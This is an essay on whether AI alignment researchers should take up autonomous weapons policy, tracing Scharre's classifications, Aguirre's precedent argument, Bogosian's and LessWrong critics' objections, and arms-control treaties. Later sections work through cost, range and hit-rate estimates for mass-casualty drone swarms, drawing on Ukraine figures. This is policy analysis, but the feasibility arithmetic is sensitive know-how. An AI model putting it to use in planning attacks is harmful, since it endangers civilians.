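# Should AI alignment researchers work on autonomous weapons policy?

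## Autonomous weapons and how alignment researchers came to argue about them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Diplomats usually write "lethal autonomous weapon", while campaigners prefer "killer robot". States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. A smaller debate, among people who work on the risks of advanced AI (AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work), is about whether their field should help write the rules for autonomous weapons. Those who think it shouldn't argue that diplomats, lawyers and campaigners already work on the issue, that a treaty could fail or do harm, and that too few people can do research on advanced AI to spare any for this work.

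### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomy in weapons, classifies weapons by the role a person plays when the weapon engages a particular target. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) sets out the scheme with examples.

With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person chooses the target and the machine helps to hit it, so the human is said to be "in the loop". The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War worked this way. A submarine crew chose a ship and fired at it. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two hydrophones and steered towards the noise of the propeller. Most guided missiles in service today are also semi-autonomous.

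A supervised autonomous weapon picks its own targets by rules programmed beforehand, while a human "on the loop" watches and can halt it. The Aegis system on American warships has such a mode for shooting down incoming missiles, because a barrage can arrive faster than anyone could approve each shot. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such systems. The operator may be too late to stop a mistaken shot and able only to prevent the next one.

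Once someone launches a fully autonomous weapon, nobody can monitor its choices or intervene. The standard example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches a wide area until its sensor picks up an enemy radar, then dives into it. The crew that launches a Harpy knows the type of target it will destroy but not which one. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz could find no other operational weapon of this type. Scharre used the Harpy as his example again in a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre*, and named India, Turkey, South Korea and China among its buyers.

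Autonomous weapons can also be sorted by what they attack, as Aguirre (2020) did in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. He worries most about weapons that target people, and FLI has campaigned to prohibit the lethal ones. He worries less about weapons that target crewed vehicles and installations, because a tank is much more likely than a person to be a lawful military target, and because large-scale destruction would fall on the enemy's forces. Weapons that target other autonomous weapons already exist as automatic missile defences. Aguirre knew of nobody who wanted to ban those on ships, though he noted that a very effective shield against ballistic missiles could upset nuclear deterrence.

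None of Scharre's examples falls into Aguirre's category of anti-personnel weapons. The Wren attacked ships, Aegis attacks missiles and aircraft, and the Harpy attacks radars. The closest example Scharre and Horowitz could find was a South Korean sentry robot, and their sources disagreed about whether it could fire without a person's authorisation. Much of the early argument was therefore about a kind of weapon that people expected but could not yet inspect.

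### Why people dispute the lines

Part of the trouble is that people use "autonomy" to mean different things. Scharre and Horowitz found at least three: how far a human supervises the machine, how complex the machine is, and which task it performs. These vary independently. A landmine and a toaster are both simple machines that run unsupervised, and the landmine is alarming only because of its task. Someone who takes "autonomous" to mean "complex" pictures the Terminator, while someone who takes it to mean "unsupervised" may picture the Harpy, a loitering munition that finds and attacks radars on its own.

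A weapon's class also depends on how a military uses it, which makes it awkward to write a treaty that defines weapons by their hardware alone. Some air-to-air missiles carry no data about a particular aircraft at launch. They fly to a point in the sky, switch on a seeker and home in on whatever matches. Scharre and Horowitz still class them as semi-autonomous, because the pilot times and aims the shot so that only the intended aircraft will be in the seeker's view. A weapon with a similar seeker, a long flight time and a wide area to search would be close to a Harpy.

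The definition is also a political matter, because it determines which existing weapons would count as autonomous. Read literally, "selects and attacks targets without a further human decision" covers Aegis in its automatic mode, and few governments would give up their missile defences. Scharre and Horowitz argued that any definition that included many existing weapons was almost certainly wrong, and they complained that campaigners had called for a ban without specifying what they wanted to ban. The Pentagon, the Red Cross and a UN special rapporteur were using similar definitions by then, but none was generally accepted.

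Eleven years on, the dispute continues. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a field in which no one agrees on what the term means. The existing American policy also confuses people. Officials often cite a rule requiring a human in the loop, but Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no such rule exists. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the policy within 90 days. Bondar and Mande (2026), in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, want the update to cover software as well as drones and missiles. The Pentagon counts a system as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and they argue that a program which merges sensor data, picks targets and assigns drones to them will soon meet that definition. Aguirre had set most such software aside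 in 2020, as AI that assists human decisions. Bondar and Mande also seem to use more than one definition themselves, since they write in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

### The alignment community and its own problem

The alignment community consists of the researchers, organisations and funders who work to make advanced AI systems do what people intend, and the forums where they argue about priorities. The main forums for this debate are the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and working time do the most good.) Lucas Perry, who interviewed Scharre for the Future of Life Institute, described the community's central fear that powerful AI whose goals do not match human values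 could lead to human extinction, or to a bad state of affairs that people could never leave.

Alignment research deals with machines that do not do what their makers wanted, and some of the worry about autonomous weapons is about the same problem. Scharre separates the fear that the weapons will fail from the fear that they will work. A weapon that performs well in trials and then attacks the wrong target when conditions change is a reliability failure that alignment researchers would recognise. But a drone that dependably finds and kills the people its owner has listed is doing what its owner intended. Alignment research would not stop it, and might make it more dependable. The harm comes from the owner's purposes, and the remedies are law, deterrence and defence.

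The two problems also differ in scale. Scharre thought the stakes of autonomous weapons might be large but were certainly not existential, unless somebody connected autonomous systems to the launch of nuclear weapons, an idea he called "basically nuts". He also said that long-term AI risk rarely came up in the weapons debates he took part in. Alignment researchers, in turn, seem to have shown little interest in autonomous weapons. The Alignment Forum's *Autonomous Weapons* page lists two posts, one of which is the interview with Scharre. Forum posts are tagged haphazardly, so the count is only a rough sign.

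### From the open letter to Aguirre's post

The little contact there was came through a few people, chiefly Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In July 2015 Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, announced an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. FLI organised the letter, and the idea was Russell's, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported that the first signatories included over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, later reported 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed the letter. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) announced that Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, who had co-founded CSER,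 a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, had also signed.

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The ban would cover weapons such as armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet preset criteria, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones. The signatories mainly argued that because autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare materials, an arms race would end with them being mass-produced cheaply and sold to terrorists, dictators and warlords, making them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They also feared a public backlash against their own field if it became known for weapons. The letter does not mention misaligned advanced AI. Organisations that worry about advanced AI took up autonomous weapons partly because of who was organising,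 and the argument connecting the two issues came later.

In November 2017 Russell presented *Slaughterbots* in Geneva, at an event that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hosted during a CCW meeting. The short fictional film shows swarms of cheap armed micro-drones carrying out assassinations and terrorist attacks. Russell warns at the end of the film that the technology already exists (Cussins, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*, 2017). The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the alignment research centre that Russell led, publicised the film in a news item, *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017). Scharre later said that he agreed with Russell about the engineering but disagreed about how societies would respond, particularly about countermeasures and how well states could keep such drones from spreading.

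The first detailed dissent on the Effective Altruism Forum came the same year from Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit. Elon Musk and more than 100 experts had asked the UN for a ban that August, and Bogosian urged the community not to join them. He saw no clear case that robotic weapons would increase total deaths in war. He also thought that military AI, under scrutiny from ethics panels and international watchdogs, would be a good place to test the safety and reliability of AI in general, and that the community should take part in that work rather than in "a foolhardy dream of banning valuable weaponry". He disclosed that he had just begun a research proposal for the Army Research Office, but said his opinions predated it. One commenter raised a concern more typical of the forum, that states would find it harder to share information and coordinate on AI development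 as AI became more important to armies. Bogosian answered that secrecy about military AI need not spread to the rest of the field. In 2019 he published a longer post that again advised against spending effort on opposing the weapons.

Perry opened FLI's interview with Scharre, released in March 2020, by asking how the world could hope to manage advanced AI if it could not even agree that AI should not make the decision to kill. Scharre was sympathetic but doubted that an arms race had begun, and said he struggled to name any military programme clearly aimed at building fully autonomous weapons. That remark is now dated, because in September 2026 the US defence secretary ordered preparations for a separate autonomous warfare command, with a target date of October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

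Aguirre's post followed in November 2020. He wrote it because he and his colleagues had "gathered the strong impression" that parts of the effective altruism movement doubted the importance of autonomous weapons, although he had not seen anyone make the argument in detail or in writing. Bogosian had done so in two earlier posts, which Aguirre found only after finishing his own, as he acknowledged when a commenter pointed them out. Aguirre was arguing with people who accepted that AI could be catastrophic but still ranked autonomous weapons low, not with AI researchers at large. By his account, when FLI polled leading researchers on a list of principles for AI, the one against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons drew the most support.

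### Aguirre's three objections

Aguirre sorted the arguments against his view into three classes: that autonomous weapons are a net good, that they are inevitable, and that they are "somebody else's problem", with less at stake than in other issues that could use the same effort. He replied to the first that saving soldiers' lives could not make up for even a modest rise in the risk of nuclear war. He answered the second by citing past arms-control agreements. He dismissed the third because he thought an agreement on weapons would make later agreements on AI easier, which made the issue relevant to people concerned with advanced AI. In a footnote he addressed a worry he called more pernicious, that campaigning would antagonise the American military and reduce the campaigners' influence on other matters. He thought this misguided, since limits on the weapons would serve American security and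 the US government does not hold a single view.

A person can agree with Aguirre that the weapons are dangerous and that a treaty is possible, and still conclude that alignment researchers should leave the work to others. The two sides then disagree about how to rank problems. Aguirre used the effective altruists' own test when he called the issue "important, tractable and neglected". Importance is how much is at stake, tractability is how far extra effort would go towards solving the problem, and neglectedness is how little effort it already gets. Neglectedness matters because a newcomer can usually add more where few people are working.

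Aguirre argued at length that autonomous weapons were important but gave only one sentence to neglectedness, saying that a small number of very active non-governmental organisations worked on the issue and the public knew little about it. Bogosian commented under the post that the bare minimum would be to compare advocacy on autonomous weapons with advocacy on other new military technology, such as hypersonic missiles and AI-enabled cyberweapons. Aguirre agreed that other technologies deserved more attention but replied that this was no reason to ignore autonomous weapons. That is true, but it does not help a researcher who can work on only one of these problems decide which to choose.

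## The case for engaging: practice for governing advanced AI

Aguirre answers the researcher who must choose with the precedent argument. If governments had already learned to limit autonomous weapons, they would have an example to follow when they came to limit advanced AI, and people who knew how to reach such agreements. A researcher who spent a year on weapons policy would therefore still be working indirectly on advanced AI. Aguirre put this argument ahead of his two other reasons for engaging, which concern mass killing and wider war, and said it mattered particularly to FLI and to effective altruists.

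### From weapons to advanced AI

The argument starts with the prediction that companies or countries will set safety aside to finish first in AI if they come to believe that finishing second would be a catastrophe for them. No single country can stop that, so rivals will have to agree on limits, probably with their armed forces taking part. Aguirre thought it very unlikely that the methods and institutions for such an agreement would appear quickly or from nowhere. They might grow out of bodies that already write rules for AI, such as the European Union or the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But these bodies tend to leave out military questions deliberately because members agree more easily without them, so they get no practice with the rivalries he expected to cause the most trouble. Negotiations over autonomous weapons would provide that practice.

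Practice on one problem helps with another only if the two are alike, and Aguirre listed seven ways in which autonomous weapons and advanced AI are. A race is natural and dangerous in both cases. Governments and armies are certain to be involved in autonomous weapons, while governments are likely to be involved in advanced AI and armies may be. Both fields are prone to secrecy, both raise hard questions about who is responsible when a machine does harm, and both involve machines that people may be unable to predict or control. The last parallel is that early versions are dangerous because they are incompetent and later versions because they are competent, which is close to Scharre's distinction between weapons that fail and weapons that work. Rules that only require the machine to be reliable would do nothing about the later danger, and regulators of advanced AI could face the same problem.

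Aguirre saw parallels in the engineering too. It may be far easier to build a weapon that kills enemies effectively than one that also obeys the laws of war, and he suggested that the lawful weapon might need an AI as generally capable as a person. Alignment researchers worry about a similar gap between a system that is good at reaching goals and one that reaches the goals people intended. He also described a dilemma. A weapon that can refuse illegal orders may also defy its commanders at other times, but with one that cannot refuse, an officer planning an atrocity no longer has to worry that the troops will say no. He hoped that having to face these problems would make armies more cautious about AI in general, and that some of this caution would spread to developers outside the military.

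One of these technical parallels got a cool reception on LessWrong. An army wants its weapons to be predictable to their users but unpredictable to the enemy, who could otherwise exploit them. Aguirre, posting as aaguirre, proposed studying whether a system can be both, since the same question would come up in any world with several powerful AIs in strong competition. One commenter replied that computer security had already settled the matter, because engineers make a system hard to exploit by making its behaviour understandable, and use randomness only in narrow, well-understood places such as private keys. The commenter added that anyone doing alignment in an adversarial environment had probably lost long before. The commenter was assuming a single system that its makers must get right, whereas Aguirre was thinking of several systems with different owners. Still, the reply suggests that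 work on weapons would give alignment researchers more practice in diplomacy than in their own technical problem.

Aguirre's argument depends most on the parallel between an arms race and a race to build advanced AI. He wrote that an agreement on weapons would set a precedent "by recognizing that even each participant's interests are better served" by some cooperation. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that participants in an arms race often recognise this and race anyway. Suppose that two states are each deciding whether to build a weapon. Each would most like to be the only one that has it, followed by neither having it, then both having it, and finally only its rival having it. Each state does better by building the weapon whatever its rival does, so both build it and end up worse off than if neither had. Aguirre agreed with the commenter and apologised for writing unclearly.

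Governments could learn something about races from a treaty on autonomous weapons if it changed the incentives, for instance by letting each side check that the other was complying. If states signed because none of them much wanted the weapons, they would never have been in a race, and governments would learn little from their success about governing advanced AI, which many governments and companies want.

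### Whether this is the easiest agreement available

Aguirre recognised that governing autonomous weapons would be difficult, but he called it the "easiest possible opportunity" for a win in coordination among military powers. One reason he gave was that AI researchers overwhelmingly opposed an arms race, so governments would hear much the same advice from the people who understood the technology. Another was that the public disliked the weapons. In one survey, 61% of respondents opposed their use and 22% supported it, and in a European poll 73% favoured a treaty to prohibit them. Aguirre noted that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had commissioned both surveys, and that another study had found such opinions easy to change. His last reason was that few companies were yet making money from weapons that a treaty might ban, so no strong lobby defended them.

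Bogosian replied under Aguirre's post that defence companies could well start to lobby, and that appeals to national security would be a formidable force in domestic politics. He expected governments to agree more easily on civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connectivity. Aguirre wasn't sure why they would, and said that easy agreement might mean there was little to gain from it. He wrote that, to a first approximation, nobody cares about a treaty on internet connectivity. He wanted to show that states could agree on something that mattered to their armies.

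That is a fair reply, but it weakens the claim that autonomous weapons are an easy place to start. An agreement is good practice for governing advanced AI if armies give up something they value, but the more they value it, the harder it is to get them to sign. Bogosian conceded that AI weapons looked like a relatively easy subject for military powers in 2020, but predicted that they would become harder the more useful they were in battle. The Pentagon is now preparing a command for autonomous warfare, so his prediction looks more realistic than Aguirre's hope that the lobby would stay weak.

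Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in slides for ICML, a machine-learning conference, although they wish that nobody had ever developed killer robots. They think autonomous weapons are already too common and too useful for a ban to win enough support. They add that the weapons states do ban tend to be both inhumane and not very effective. They would rather limit how armies develop and use autonomous weapons, and how much autonomy the weapons have, so that they supplement human-operated weapons instead of replacing them. If they are right about what states ban, the precedent argument has a further problem. Advanced AI promises to be extremely useful, so bans on weapons that armies could do without are a poor guide to governing it. Limits on a weapon that armies continue to use would be a closer match.

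Rohin Shah's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* (2021), an issue of his newsletter for alignment researchers, carried two opinions of Aguirre's post. A contributor named Nicholas agreed completely that the weapons offered a trial run. He argued that technical safety researchers already work on present-day versions of the alignment problem, while people who study governance have fewer such cases, so an agreement on weapons could test institutions and give them credibility. But he doubted that the community should take up the issue, because getting every state to sign would be difficult. A treaty might weaken the states that joined without slowing the others, and states have struggled to contain even nuclear weapons, which are much more complex to develop and much harder to hide. Shah remained uncertain. He had never thought that work on autonomous weapons was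 obviously good, and he liked the post because someone had finally made the case for it.

### Scharre's weaker version

Scharre defended a more modest form of the argument in the Future of Life Institute interview. He thought that anyone worried about advanced AI could reasonably see value in countries agreeing on some rules for autonomous weapons, "even if the specific rules don't really matter that much", because they would gain "institutional muscle memory". Officials, military officers, AI scientists and campaigners would get used to meeting and agreeing on limits, and would already know one another when the next problem came along. He didn't think the CCW was ideal for this, but he thought people had to work with the institutions that exist.

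Scharre's one piece of evidence was that the people and working relationships behind the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots came out of earlier successful campaigns to ban landmines and then cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. So skills and contacts do carry over from a campaign against one weapon to a campaign against another. He was more cautious about advanced AI, and said "probably" each time he described the benefit there.

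This version avoids some of the objections to Aguirre's. Negotiators would still form relationships if the treaty's rules were weak, and it doesn't much matter whether a drone technically resembles an advanced AI system. But many other negotiations could produce the same habits. Diplomats who worked on AI in nuclear command systems, or on AI-enabled cyberattacks, would also get to know one another. An agreement on advanced AI would also need the companies that build it and engineers who can tell what those companies are doing, and a network of disarmament campaigners and arms-control diplomats may include few of either.

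People can also learn bad habits from a negotiation. Delegates who meet for years without settling anything become skilled at delay, and governments that want no limits on AI learn which procedural objections work. Scharre spoke of the value of reaching "any kind of agreement", so even his version of the practice argument seems to depend on the talks producing one. The argument also gives a clearer reason for a few alignment researchers to attend than for many to change careers, since a handful of people who know both fields could make most of the introductions.

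### Objections from LessWrong

Two LessWrong commenters, Ben and Oliver, doubted that a weapons treaty would help with advanced AI at all. Ben thought there was at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful system would come out of attempts to do science and engineering or to build profitable services, and he didn't see why treaties about warfare would be suitable for either. Aguirre accepted that private companies might build advanced AI while armies and governments played a minor part. He said the weapons work would then be less relevant, and international work at places like the OECD much more relevant, but that it made sense to prepare for several possibilities because nobody knew what would happen. Ben agreed that the military possibility was worth working on.

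Aguirre's later writing strengthens Ben's objection. In 2023 FLI called for a pause in training the largest AI systems. Defending the call afterwards, Aguirre described an out-of-control race to run ever larger experiments, and argued that a company that paused alone would face the same competitive pressure that was driving the race. He wanted outside bodies to have the power to keep a pause in place until a developer had shown them that it was safe to continue. He also proposed monitoring computation in large, known clusters of chips. These measures would govern companies and data centres, but an inspector checking whether a drone needed a person's approval before it attacked would have to examine software that its owner could replace after the inspection. The two problems may therefore need some of the same diplomats but quite different methods of checking, and the weapons may be harder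 to check.

The thread's other main objection was Ben's fear that a treaty on autonomous weapons would use up the willingness of countries and companies to accept global rules. He also expected that such a treaty would improve neither the military use of AI nor the development of advanced AI. Aguirre saw no reason to think that the willingness to accept global rules was in fixed supply. His intuition was that each agreement creates precedents and mechanisms that help with the next. He would choose a sensible treaty on powerful AI over a treaty on weapons, but he doubted that anyone would have to choose. He did allow that treaties might be like domestic lawmaking, where a party has only so much political capital.

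Ben then explained that he meant goodwill between regulators and the people they regulate. If AI companies saw governments adopt a pointless and costly rule about military systems, they would expect more of the same and resist whatever came next. Oliver worried about the reputation of the people asking for rules. FLI works on both autonomous weapons and advanced AI, so if it campaigned for a bad weapons treaty, policymakers would have less reason to trust it about advanced AI, where he thought the stakes were higher. For that reason, the idea of a test case appealed to him less than it did to Aguirre. Oliver also had a low opinion of regulation in general, which Aguirre did not share.

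Both sides were arguing mostly from intuition, and they disagreed less than it seemed. Ben and Oliver objected to a bad agreement and didn't claim that every agreement uses up trust, so much depends on what the treaty would contain. Ben's example of a bad rule was a requirement for a human in the loop that an army could satisfy by having someone in an office press "confirm" at every prompt, without understanding what the machine was about to do. He thought campaigners should write a workable proposal before they began to campaign. Aguirre had sketched one in his post. States would first ban well-defined types of weapon with a high potential for abuse and little military value to major powers, such as slaughterbots. For other weapons, they could agree on human control, limits to proliferation, and ways to track a weapon and attribute an attack to whoever launched it. He also told the LessWrong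 critics that real experts had produced all sorts of good ideas when they met to discuss what to do, but this still falls short of the draft Ben wanted.

Bogosian raised a different problem, the precedent that a ban on autonomous weapons would set. "We don't want to lay the groundwork for a ban on AGI," he wrote, because he wanted AGI to be developed safely and responsibly, and he thought a weapons ban would throw away a chance to practise that. Aguirre answered that people should practise deciding, together with potential enemies, which human decisions may be handed over to machines, and then enforcing the answer. Engineers could still learn from non-lethal systems and from defences against autonomous weapons. But Aguirre later published an essay, listed on his LessWrong profile, whose subtitle urges people "to not develop superhuman general-purpose artificial intelligence". Someone who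 holds that view might well want a successful weapons ban to cite as a precedent, while someone who agrees with Bogosian might accept every step of the precedent argument and count the precedent against the ban.

### The treaties that both sides cite

Bogosian asked whether the landmine ban had taught anyone much that would help with advanced AI, and answered "I don't know. Maybe." Aguirre thought the ban was good but the wrong comparison, and preferred the Biological Weapons Convention. On LessWrong, he also cited the Outer Space Treaty and called both it and the convention "almost unreservedly good".

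The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and now has nearly 190 members, including all the major military powers. It forbids them to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union sponsored the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Members later spent years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Aguirre credited agreements like this one with avoiding arms races and with sparing the biotechnology industry a reputation for making horrifying weapons. He may be right about the industry. The record on arms races is much worse, because the Soviet Union kept racing after it signed, and the United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969.

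The convention offers the best example of one agreement leading to another. It committed its members to keep negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, which armies had found more useful. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and provided for inspectors, which the earlier treaty lacked. Aguirre hopes for roughly this sequence, in which states begin with the easier ban and do better on the harder one. The commitment wasn't the only cause, since the Cold War had ended in the meantime. The second treaty also took 21 years, which is a long time for anyone who expects advanced AI within a decade.

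Bogosian chose the landmine ban because a mine, which attacks whoever sets it off, is technically a kind of autonomous weapon. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Scharre explained that armies could use mines lawfully if they marked and recorded their minefields so that someone could clear them afterwards, but many scattered mines from aircraft instead. Campaigners concluded that armies would not use mines responsibly and set out to ban them. The treaty opened for signature in 1997 and has about 160 members, which report on their own compliance and have no permanent inspectorate to check it. Yemen, a member, has admitted that its troops laid mines in 2011.

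Many of the same campaigners went on to push for the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which supports Scharre's point about relationships. But the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all worried about Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine ban. The campaigners built a network that could produce treaties among willing states, but Aguirre thinks advanced AI will need agreement between rivals.

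Rival powers did join the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it five years after the Cuban Missile Crisis, China joined later, and more than 110 states are now members. The treaty provides no way to inspect satellites in orbit, but no country is known to have broken the ban. In 2024, however, American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied.

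Oliver still objected to treating this treaty as an obvious success. He said that legal experts he had consulted for an earlier investigation found it ambiguous, barely binding and unlikely to last. He also thought that it obstructed industry in space by making private property there almost impossible. He accepted that it had probably helped to keep weapons out of space, but wasn't sure that this had made the world safer. Aguirre blamed governments for failing to update the treaty, and asked how a breakdown of the talks in 1967 could have led to anything better. Oliver replied that laws are predictably harder to abolish than to pass, so people who propose them should take responsibility for their long-term effects. His point is fairly strong for AI rules, because their definitions may go out of date in a few years.

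For the precedent argument, the Outer Space Treaty's timing matters more than its effect on asteroid mining. The treaty drew on the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which had banned military activity on that continent, and in 1971 states applied the same idea to nuclear weapons on the seabed. The superpowers thus reached three related agreements in twelve years during the Cold War, each time giving up an option that neither yet relied on. This is good evidence that agreements between rivals can build on one another, but weaker evidence about autonomous weapons in general, because armies have used some of them for decades. The pattern might still fit swarms of small anti-personnel drones, if states acted before their armies came to depend on them. It might also fit the most advanced AI systems, which do not exist yet, but for those governments could copy the Outer Space Treaty directly and would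 not need to practise on drones first.

### What civilian AI agreements leave out

Aguirre's observation about civilian bodies has held up well since 2020. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature the same year, excludes national defence. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, also from 2024, covers only "the non-military domain". A diplomat who had worked on all three would have had little need to consider what military leaders might accept.

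But these exclusions can also be used against Aguirre's argument. Governments concluded all three agreements within a few years, while the much older talks on autonomous weapons were still going on. Aguirre himself said that civilian bodies avoid military questions because doing so makes agreement easier. If most of the danger from advanced AI comes from companies, negotiators may do better to keep excluding militaries and extend the civilian rules they already have.

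Military powers have also reached at least one agreement on what to leave to AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no means of verification, and neither leader was known to want AI to make that decision. It suggests that a narrow promise about nuclear launch was easier to get than a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the two governments made it without first agreeing on those weapons.

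## The case for engaging: a possible cause of mass killing and wider war

Aguirre gave two more reasons for engaging, neither of which depends on advanced AI. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, he argued that swarms of anti-personnel drones would be weapons of mass destruction, and that an arms race in autonomous weapons of all kinds would make a large war more likely. Someone who rejects the precedent argument could still accept either reason.

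### What a massacre would cost

Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill many others without an army or much other support. Guns and tanks don't qualify, because they kill roughly in proportion to the number of people operating them. The microdrones in *Slaughterbots* would qualify. Each carries a bullet and has roughly the parts of a smartphone, and Aguirre thought mass production could bring the price down to $100.

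He then estimated the cost per death. If half the drones succeed, each death takes two drones, or $200, and delivery doubles that to $400. An attack that killed 100,000 people would therefore cost $40 million and use 200,000 drones, which he thought might fit in a 40-foot shipping container. That would be tight but possible, since the container holds about 67 cubic metres, or a third of a litre per drone, and the drones would weigh 20 tonnes at 100 grams each.

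For comparison, Aguirre cited an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on downtown San Francisco would kill 200,000 people. He put the price of a warhead at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, on top of billions for development. In a 2022 book chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, then at CSER, checked this comparison. They cited estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. If one of those killed 200,000 people, each death would cost between $90 and $265, excluding the missile and the development programme. They concluded that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so.

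Aguirre also had concerns besides price. Drones need no uranium, and they are safe to ship and hard to detect in transit. They leave a city standing, so an attacker could move in afterwards. Their software could pick out victims by uniform, language or ethnic group. A responsible army might use that ability to spare children and the wounded, but Aguirre expected it to make the weapons more tempting to use, because attackers could tell themselves they were killing only the right people.

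### Bogosian's objections

Bogosian answered in a comment under the post that the film was three years old and nobody seemed to be developing such drones publicly, which suggested that they were harder to build or less useful than the film implied. The reply cited Turkey's Kargu drone. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Kargu-2 had attacked retreating soldiers in Libya without a human operator. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman et al., 2024) cites at least 14 other models whose specifications suggest that they can find and attack individual people. The paper adds that manufacturers and governments are often vague about what these weapons do on their own, so it is hard to know how many people they have killed, if any.

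Bogosian's best objection was about range. He wrote that $100 drones could fly only about 100 metres, and that consumer drones with a range of one to eight kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, gave small drones a longer range of one or two kilometres, with ten minutes of battery life. But even a circle with a two-kilometre radius covers only about 12.6 square kilometres, where roughly 250,000 people would live in a city as dense as Paris. An attacker would have to kill two in every five of them to kill 100,000 people from one container.

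Most of those people would be indoors or in vehicles. Bogosian expected the first explosions to warn everyone else, and the drones to run out of power within minutes. An attacker could wait until the drones had spread out, but people would notice them overhead. Several containers would cover more ground but be harder to coordinate, especially if someone jammed the drones' radio links. A city that expected attacks could cover its pavements and install anti-drone guns, and its residents could carry helmets, umbrellas or cricket bats. Bogosian also thought that no terrorist group could manufacture hundreds of thousands of drones, and that it was unrealistic to imagine an army building them and then losing them to terrorists.

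Aguirre called this highly speculative. He thought Bogosian was assuming that attackers would improve little while defenders protected every place where people gather. Even if the defences worked, he said, people would have to pay for them and live with the fear. Bogosian replied that anyone who imagines better attacks should imagine better defences too. The two agreed that a small state was more likely than a terrorist group to kill thousands of people this way. But Aguirre added that weapons pass from states to armed groups, as they have from Syria to Hezbollah.

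### Costs and numbers in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers a rough check on these figures, because both armies buy drones in bulk and use them against people who fight back. Ukraine alone produced about two million in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, which summarises a CSIS report. The 200,000 in Aguirre's example is a tenth of that. A state at war can clearly manufacture drones on this scale, although Bogosian may still be right about terrorists.

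Guidance has become cheap too. One Ukrainian company mass-produces a $50 to $100 module that navigates the last stretch of a drone's flight, so the drone no longer needs a steady radio link or a very skilled pilot. This kind of guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, and an attack that once took eight or nine drones often takes one or two. Compared with these rates, Aguirre's assumption that half would succeed doesn't look too high. But many of these targets are vehicles or positions that a soldier has already chosen, and a hit doesn't always kill anyone.

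Aguirre's price looks too low. UNIAN's *Українські дрони з ШІ "розносять" російську логістику в глибокому тилу*, a Ukrainian news agency's summary of a Forbes report, gives a price of a few hundred to a few thousand dollars per drone. Suppose each drone costs $400 and carries a $100 module, and three in four hit their targets. Each hit then costs about $670, or $1,300 if we double the cost to cover delivery, as Aguirre does. If every hit killed someone, 100,000 deaths would cost about $130 million. That is three times his figure, but most governments could still afford it.

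Bogosian was right that an attacker can't get long range for the price of a toy. Ukraine's Hornet, a long-range drone that can recognise targets for itself, sells for under $6,000, according to *Ukraina hoiab odavate droonide abil vaenlase tagalat surve all*, a report by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR. A Hornet flies to the target area by itself, so an attacker wouldn't pay separately for delivery, but at Aguirre's success rate each death would still cost $12,000, and 100,000 deaths would cost $1.2 billion.

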